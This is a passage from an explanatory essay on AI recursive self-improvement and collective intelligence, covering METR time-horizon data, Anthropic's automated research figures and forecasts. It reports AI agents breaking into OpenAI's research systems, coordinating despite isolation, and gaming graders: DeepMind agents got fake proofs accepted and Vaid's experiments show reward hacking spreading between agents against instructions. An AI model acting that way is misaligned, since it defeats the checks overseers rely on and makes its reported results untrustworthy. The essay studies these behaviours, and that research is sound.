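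The next threshold is AI ability doubling within weeks without human work. Testing this requires a measure of ability that can double. A Legg–Hutter score can't exceed 1, so a system that scored 0.6 could never double its score, however much it improved. AI companies have avoided this problem by comparing the pace of progress with that of the past. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, which a model can reach either by being a superhuman research scientist or by producing new generations of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, the time per generation shrinks to four weeks, so four months at that pace would produce about four generations.

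Faster research doesn't by itself show that AI caused the speedup, because more chips or more staff can have the same effect. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, had to clarify a similar threshold in April 2026. Its policy had referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one, and readers noticed that this might mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic meant progress. Doubling progress is the higher bar if researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for the same chips. In February, Anthropic had also admitted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached a lower threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. If a developer with full access to its own model finds this hard, outsiders may not know that a takeoff has begun until it is well under way.

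A LessWrong post, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, criticises OpenAI's threshold as impossible to measure and too late to be useful. The post proposes halting development once METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This measure has the advantage that it can keep doubling. The complaint about lateness is fair if the threshold is meant as a warning, but an arrival threshold should be passed only once the event it marks has happened.

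The highest threshold is for one system to do better on every problem on an agreed list than the rest of the world working together without it. Nobody could organise such a contest, so we would have to infer from the system's actions whether it had passed. Yudkowsky thought an AI could become unstoppable well before this point, so the threshold is a poor guide to when the danger starts.

### Where the definitions decide the order

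Two further conditions make the transitions separate events. First, the system that meets the highest takeoff threshold must belong to a single project, because a superorganism that included everyone would leave no "everyone else" to exceed. Second, the superorganism's intelligence must come from many people and machines, as the call for papers for the Brussels workshop required. The table shows which orders follow from the definitions with these conditions added.

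| | AI does most AI research | Ability doubles within weeks without human work | One system exceeds everyone else combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network solves problems no individual can** | Fixed: superorganism first | Fixed: superorganism first | Fixed: superorganism first |
| **Network directs its members more than they direct it** | Open | Open | Fixed: superorganism first, if at all |
| **Network acts as one agent with its own goals** | Open | Open | Fixed: superorganism first, if at all |

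The answer in the top row follows from the definitions and the undisputed fact that people were solving problems together long before AI existed. Choosing this threshold therefore decides in advance which comes first.

The other two fixed cells follow from the condition that the superorganism's intelligence must be spread out. Once a single system is more intelligent than everyone else combined, most of the world's intelligence is in one place, so no superorganism can form while that lasts. However, if the AI leaves humanity behind, as Goertzel expected some to do, the remaining people and machines could still form a superorganism later.

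The four open cells are partly linked. If ability doubles without human work, AI must already be doing most of the research. A superorganism that arrives before AI does most AI research therefore also arrives before the rapid doubling, but a superorganism could also arrive between the two.

The companies whose AIs share every improvement could pass both takeoff thresholds without any one system exceeding the rest combined. But if their network no longer included people, it would not be Heylighen's superorganism.

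## How far has AI come in improving AI?

By late 2026, the AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's new code and led about a quarter of its research, and the company was probably improving its models twice as fast as before. This was already recursive self-improvement of a sort, though Anthropic's staff still chose most of what to work on. Whether it could lead to a hard takeoff depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, which is much harder to measure than Claude's share of the code.

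### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, giving the model the same tasks, and finding the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On that trend, they would reach two months of full-time work, the LessWrong post's proposed point for halting development, around the end of 2027.

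The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Some of METR's human completion times come from only a few attempts, and some are estimates for tasks that nobody finished. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

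Some doublings are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Part of the early rise was easy for this reason, but recent models are well past 30 minutes.

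Forecasters have found the measure hard to use. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already looked much too low, because a new model had scored about 12 hours. The uncertainty on that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original guess, though METR had added harder tasks in the meantime.

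All of these tasks have a clear goal, and models do worse without one. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Everyday research seems to be harder for AI than METR's tasks, too. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. In METR's tests, the best public models succeed about as often on 27-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with those found in company data, requiring 80 per cent success for both. The projected horizons were 33 times as long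 for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

A constant gap like this would matter less than it seems, because the real horizon would double just as quickly and be only a year or two behind. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. If that continues, time horizons are a poor guide to when AI could take over research.

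### Inside the companies

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share above 80 per cent in May 2026, and a securities filing in October put it above 90 per cent for September. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the multiple was more than 45 by the third quarter. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the real gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. When the company polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much.

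Claude is strongest when somebody else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Choosing what to do next is a different skill. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64 per cent itself, which doesn't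 mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when they had gone wrong.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's research AI performs. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated each kind on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

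By this estimate, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The estimate may be too high because an AI model rated the work of AI models, and the share of work that AI leads may differ from its share of the progress. Even if accurate, the figure is below the stricter threshold, at which AI chooses, runs and judges most of the experiments, though six more months of similar growth would bring it close.

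OpenAI found the same division of labour. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what its agents wrote, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In August 2026 its researchers were running more experiments per person than ever before, but they also had far more computing power than a year earlier, so agents explain only part of the increase.

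### Has progress itself sped up?

A company could automate most of its coding without improving its models any faster, if something else was limiting its progress. METR therefore sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to look at internal data and interview about fifteen employees. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

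Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested two reasons why Anthropic's figure was higher: the index may have understated its earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear goals, but that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

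METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current 1.9-fold speed-up. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The guess is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Anthropic said in its securities filing that it might be about to meet its own threshold for AI doubling progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and saw only the public version of the findings.

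### How strong is the feedback?

Forecasters describe the strength of the loop with a number called *r*. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort ever put into the software doubles. Software efficiency means how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. If *r* is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient, and if *r* is 0.5, about 1.4 times.

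Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling the software's efficiency then lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each doubling of the total research effort takes twice as much work as the last. When *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. When *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the workload, so progress accelerates even without new chips.

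Suppose a company has done 100 units of research so far, and its AIs do 100 units a year. Doubling the total takes them 12 months. If *r* is 1.2, the software is then 2.3 times as efficient and the AIs do 230 units a year. The next doubling takes 200 units of work, which they finish in 10.4 months. The table continues the calculation, assuming that the company upgrades its AI researchers only at the end of each doubling.

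| Doubling of total effort | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| 3rd | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| 5th | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| 10th | 41.8 | 12 | 3.4 |

After ten doublings at *r* = 1.2, the software is about 4,100 times as efficient, but it takes nearly six years to get there. So a value slightly above 1 produces acceleration without a hard takeoff, unless the first doubling is already very quick. At *r* = 2 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the whole process is over within two years. (In the growth equation from 1998, *k* equals 2 − 1/*r* under these assumptions, so it passes 1 exactly when *r* does.)

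Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last at the bottom of the range, and about a sixth as long as the last at the top. The range includes both the fizzle and the explosion that Yudkowsky described in 2013, so the estimates do little to settle which to expect.

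The range is hard to narrow because nobody has watched software improve for long on a fixed set of chips. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the computing power behind the largest training runs grew about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Some of those algorithms may work only at large scale, in which case researchers who couldn't get more chips would never have found them.

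Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asked what METR's findings imply for the loop, and divided it into three links:

- Better models provide more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.
- More labour has to add to the total research effort even if computing power doesn't keep up. Anthropic sped up although computing power was growing no faster than before, which counts against the strictest version of this worry. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow things down later.
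- More effort has to produce better models. Davidson thinks this link is only a little stronger than he had believed.

Davidson concluded that an accelerating loop had become more likely but "still could go either way". He did not give a new estimate of *r*. Even without acceleration, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

### Forecasts

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its members, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised their estimate to 75 per cent.

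METR's findings changed their minds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They reached dates in several ways:

| Method | Expected date |
|---|---|
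| Extend the recent growth in AI's research skill | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all depend heavily on what one company has measured or let METR see. The group's model had also failed to predict the speed-up it was now using. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4 per cent. The last date in the table moves later if the model must also match a slower speed-up in May.

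Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional forecasting records.

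The panel answered in April and May, before METR's investigation. Its milestone could also be delayed for years by a single occupation that is hard to automate. But beating top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone, so the difference in wording can't explain a gap of two decades between the forecasts. The disagreement is mostly about whether automating AI research would quickly lead to automating everything else.

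AI researchers disagree as well. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Most expected coding assistants to turn gradually into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the companies.

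The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion". Academics also had no access to the companies' internal models, which may partly explain the split.

### What is left of the sceptical case?

Sceptics can still say in 2026, as they always could, that nobody has seen runaway self-improvement. EURISKO and Engelbart's tools both levelled off. But some of the reasons people gave for why it hasn't happened no longer hold.

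There is now evidence against the claim that AI can't do real research. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

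Another view was that AI helped researchers too little to change the overall pace of progress. This was reasonable in spring 2026, and Todd held it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, and guessed that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. If METR is right that the pace had roughly doubled by October, Redwood's guess was much closer.

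The objection about checkable work has held up better. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and the index METR used also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers. AI might improve twice as fast on such tasks without improving any faster at deciding which research is worth doing.

A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop is running away. Even if *r* is below 1, adding many AI workers to a company should speed it up once, before progress slows again as the problems get harder. To tell the difference, METR would need to see the pace keep rising while computing power grew no faster than before, which one year of data can't show. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

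### Compared with the seed AI of 2001

Claude writes code to train other models and runs experiments to see what works. Anthropic then uses the results to train a successor, leaving the old model unchanged, whereas Yudkowsky's seed AI would have rewritten itself. Each round takes many people, many copies of the model and large data centres, so the training delays that Sandberg expected apply.

People can also interrupt the process. In July 2026, after agents broke into its research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards successful attempts. In Yudkowsky's table, the cautious designer had to assume that nobody would get a chance to interrupt the process.

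The present loop is closer to the 2001 picture in how local it is. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Many said that selling such a model would help competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions, which it said were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it knows things that its competitors don't know and could use.

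## How far have groups of people and AI agents come in thinking as one?

A superorganism would probably form gradually. Long before it was complete, we would expect some groups to do things their best member couldn't, coordinate without anyone in charge, and pass habits from one member to the next. Researchers have looked for these signs in small groups of people, in people working with AI and, since early 2026, in very large groups of AI agents.

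### Groups of people

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have something similar. They put 699 people into groups of two to five. According to Harvard Kennedy School's summary, the 192 groups worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and the researchers called the common factor "c". A group's c was not strongly related to the average intelligence of its members or to the intelligence of its most intelligent member.

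Evans and colleagues cite this result to support their view that intelligence is always social. But the result shows only that some groups consistently do better than others. To find out whether a group outdoes its best member, we would also need to know how well that member does alone on the same tasks.

The collective intelligence factor, c, also looks weaker than it did in 2010. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined eight samples covering 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and group performance on a separate task, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences between groups. Most of the studies hadn't checked whether the members' own intelligence explained the result. According to *High-performing teams*, individual IQ predicted performance even less well, with a correlation of 0.06, but that was based on only five samples, and Rowe and colleagues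 thought it was too early to say that c was better. *High-performing teams* also describes a review in which c appeared only for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles. On tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity, groups seemed to have several separate abilities. A superorganism would have to do a lot of planning and deal with a lot of conflict.

### People with AI

Heylighen's slogan about a brain plus something does not hold on average when researchers compare people who use AI with the same AI working alone.

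Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

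This comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, because it picks the better partner after the results are known, and that partner's score includes some luck. Results varied a lot between studies, and combinations did better when people and AI took on different parts of the task. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, so there are probably some errors. Still, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same three researchers, found a shortfall of 0.23 using almost entirely different studies and mostly older kinds of AI.

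In the 2024 analysis, combining people with AI improved results when the human was the stronger partner and worsened them when the AI was. AI is becoming the stronger partner at more tasks, which is a bad sign for a superorganism in which people do much of the thinking. Some of the loss may be avoidable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same data and found that combinations did better when people learned how their answers had turned out, perhaps because this taught them when to trust the AI.

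Some pairings of a person and an AI do better than either alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. Alone, they got 55.5 per cent right. GPT-4o got 71 per cent right by itself, and working with it raised people's scores by about 24 points. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39 per cent right by itself, but working with it still raised people's scores by about 16 points.

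People could have done this well just by recognising the better answer, so these results don't show that the pairs had ideas neither partner could have had alone. Suppose a person and a model make their mistakes independently, and the pair succeeds whenever either would have succeeded alone. The person and Llama would both fail on 0.445 × 0.61 of the questions, or 27 per cent, so together they would get 73 per cent right. A person and GPT-4o would get 87 per cent right. The real pairs got roughly 72 per cent with Llama and 80 per cent with GPT-4o.

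Riedl and Weidmann think people gained from more than the AI's correct answers, because they also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve. They compared this with experiments in which people received the AI's advice but couldn't reply to it. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong. Conversation therefore seems to help, at least with models from 2024. But if an AI gets 98 per cent of questions like these right by itself, a human partner can raise the score by at most two percentage points.

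### A debate inside one model

A single AI model may be able to get some of the benefits of a group through internal debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to several ordinary models and to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their working before they answer. The reasoning models' working was much more likely to include self-questioning, changes in point of view and the reconciling of conflicting ideas, even when the working was the same length. On one chemistry problem, R1's working included repeated objections to its earlier suggestions, while an ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues call this kind of debate a "society of thought".

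They tested in three ways whether the debate causes better answers. The tests used a number game called Countdown, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32, as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

- They found a pattern of activity inside a small reasoning model that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, the model's accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent.
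- They trained another small model with rewards for correct answers and a tidy format. It started to question and contradict itself more often, although they never rewarded it for doing so.
- They trained copies of that model on the same solved problems, written either as a dialogue or as a monologue, before the reward training began. Early in the reward training, the dialogue version got about 38 per cent right and the monologue version 28 per cent.

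A sceptic could say that the benefit comes from checking, which doesn't require a second point of view. Strengthening the "Oh!" pattern also made the model check its result about six more times per problem. People working alone say "wait, that can't be right", and the AI that counted the debates would have classed this as a conflict of perspectives. Weakening the pattern only reduced accuracy from 27.1 to 23.8 per cent, so the model hardly seemed to depend on it. The causal tests also used small models and mostly arithmetic. In one of the two models, the version with no training in dialogue eventually caught up.

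The experiments make it likely that a model reasons better when it argues with itself. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether this is a simulated group or a single mind imagining one. Either way, an isolated seed AI could also argue with itself, so the finding isn't evidence that the superorganism will come first.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. For a few days it looked as if Vinge's network was waking up. Agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

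Much of this probably came from people. According to Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*, about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and a security flaw let people post as any agent. Li tried to pick out the agents acting on their own. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals.

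Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 6 and 12 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this test and 54.8 per cent showed signs of human prompting. Li also traced six viral stories, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

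Irregular posting is only indirect evidence that somebody is typing the instructions. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But the paper contradicts itself about whether human-prompted or autonomous agents came back first, so the percentages are rough at best. Owners also influence autonomous agents, since people write the files that define each agent's beliefs and behavior (*When Agents Talk*, 2026).

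The agents also coordinated very little. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched 60,045 technical discussions and found 164 in which at least three agents had worked on something for half an hour or more. Only 6.7 per cent of those met their standard for success. The group discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar ones with a single agent, though Yee and Koh warn that the groups may have taken on harder problems. Their scoring system also rewards things like including code and tests, but doesn't measure whether the code solved the problem.

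The evidence on norms is mixed. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents on Moltbook for a month, found that they picked up each community's customs and objected when others broke them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents hardly ever argued and that their instructions explained most of what they did. Strict new limits changed their behaviour overnight, while gentler guidance had little effect. Both papers could be right if agents enforced customs, but only rarely. Moltbook is weak evidence that a society of agents will organise itself just because it is large.

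### Agents with a job to do

*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) suggests that Moltbook's agents failed to coordinate because they had nothing important to do together. Agents behave differently when they have a hard task and something at stake. METR found that in July 2026, agents coordinated during an evaluation even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is not yet clear how strongly those agents influenced each other.

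According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work together on 71 mathematics problems with a shared library of proofs. In just under an hour they correctly solved 37, and they took on different roles that nobody had assigned. Then one agent discovered a flaw in the program that marked the proofs. Within 27 minutes, the method of exploiting it had spread through the group, and the agents had got fake proofs accepted for the other 34 problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that the library automatically stored every proof the marking program accepted, so agents looking for good techniques found fake proofs instead.

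Bollen and Heylighen's learning web had a similar weakness, because it rewarded clicks on useless pages. A network that learns from its members needs a way to distinguish good work from work that only looks successful.

### How cheating spreads

The DeepMind test was a single run, so we can't tell how many agents would have found the trick by themselves. Vaid (2026) answers this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the test.

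Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. Of those who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94 per cent also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The cheaters wrote their own code, so they copied the idea of cheating rather than a teammate's code.

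Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission. Just telling a lone agent that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. But the cheat also showed agents the only method that worked, which may be why rejecting it did so little to stop others from cheating. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates helped more, as long as the cheat had not already been accepted. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

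Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network always cheated. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent within three rounds, though nobody was directing the spread. It was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. But cheating did not become a lasting custom. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat did often cheat again on a new problem, but the effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes.

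A single accepted cheat raised cheating by one OpenAI model from 44 to 96 per cent, which casts doubt on Heylighen's idea that conformity can keep free riders in check because a free rider is usually alone. The networks consisted entirely of copies of that model. Copies may cooperate more easily than people do, but they share the same weaknesses, so whatever leads one to cheat is likely to work on the others.

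How much this matters depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it may be possible to train agents that don't pass on bad habits. But Vaid notes that an earlier Claude model often copied cheats in another team's experiments. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

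### The Global Brain Argument

Susan Schneider's case for a global brain built on language models has four premises, which Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, published in the philosophy journal *Disputatio*, sets out:

1. AI keeps improving until some systems are "hyperintelligent". These are either superintelligent or "savants", which are far better than people at some things and worse at others.
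2. At least one of these systems becomes a global brain. It spans the Internet, includes or works with the leading apps and search engines, and adapts as its parts adapt.
3. People become "dynamical nodes" of that system, which means that they both send it information and respond to what it sends back.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider thought the first and third premises were already true. Chatbots were savants that could answer from much of the Internet in seconds but also made things up. Anyone who used social media was a node, because the platform learned from their behaviour and then influenced it, often by showing them whatever upset them most. Brain implants would create a closer connection, but a phone was enough. Schneider couldn't tell whether the second premise was true yet, but expected it to become true within five to ten years if current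 trends continued.

Schneider points out that governments may have systems the public knows nothing about, and that the same app can belong to several networks, so even experts may not know where one network ends and another begins. These are good reasons to be uncertain, but they also make it hard to say what would count against the second premise.

Schneider's definition of a global brain is also broad enough to include a "leashed" version that an organisation controls. Schneider's main example is a future in which Google's services become more intelligent and more closely connected. Heylighen's global brain has no controller, so a single company could build what Schneider calls a global brain without bringing about the superorganism Heylighen expected. If that company's AI improved itself quickly enough, the result might be closer to a hard takeoff.

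The fourth premise depends on what it takes to be part of a brain. A driver who follows a navigation app and sends it traffic data is a dynamical node, but it seems odd to call the driver part of a brain. Philosophers have similarly argued about whether a notebook or laptop can be part of its owner's mind. Critics of the idea say such devices exchange too little information with the brain. Schneider replies that people can be nodes even if the critics are right. That defends the premise but weakens the conclusion, because being part of a global brain then means little more than using one.

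The most useful part of the paper is what Schneider calls the megasystem control problem. Each company tests its own AI, but nobody is responsible for what happens when AIs from competing companies interact. Schneider compares testing each AI separately to studying a single bird to understand a flock. Vaid's results are a small example of the problem, even though they come from copies of the same model. A company that tested those agents only one at a time would have thought they rarely cheated.

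### Which signs have appeared?

Agents can now coordinate without a central controller when they share a task and can see each other's work, though so far people have supplied the task. Habits also spread between agents, and the best-measured example is a bad habit. A person and an AI talking together sometimes do better than either could alone, but usually they don't, and nobody has shown that a group had an idea that none of its members could have had alone.

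There is no good evidence yet of a network that keeps pursuing its own aims against the wishes of its members, or of one that directs people more than they direct it. Most of the experiments on people with AI involved one person and one system, and Vaid's networks contained no people. None of these experiments tested Heylighen's prediction, which was about very large numbers of people and machines thinking together.

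## If one came first, what would happen to the case for the other?

Few people who expected a hard takeoff or a global brain spent long considering a world where the other had already happened. Those who expected a hard takeoff usually pictured a few programmers and a fast-improving AI that the rest of the world hadn't noticed, while those who expected a global brain pictured billions of humans in a network, with no machine much cleverer than they were. If the other came first, some of their arguments would fail and a few would get stronger.

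### A stronger world for the AI to overtake

By one definition, the superorganism came first. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, told a Harvard audience in November 2025 that superintelligence had existed for thousands of years as a collective system that regulates itself. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), Weyl thinks that separating AI from people makes it dangerous and unproductive. But AI companies are automating their research inside the system Weyl describes, so a superorganism this loose does little to prevent a hard takeoff. A superorganism would change the case for a hard takeoff only if it were far more capable than today's society or far better at acting together.

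A more capable network would raise the level that an AI has to exceed. Take the growth equation dI/dt = cI^k again, with *c* at 0.1 per year. Suppose an AI starts at 1, the level the rest of the world would have without the network, and the network has made that world 100 times as able. The AI then has to climb from 1 to 100 to match it.

| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years to get from 1 to 100 | 180 | 46 | 18 |
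| Yearly growth rate on reaching 100 | 1% | 10% | 100% |

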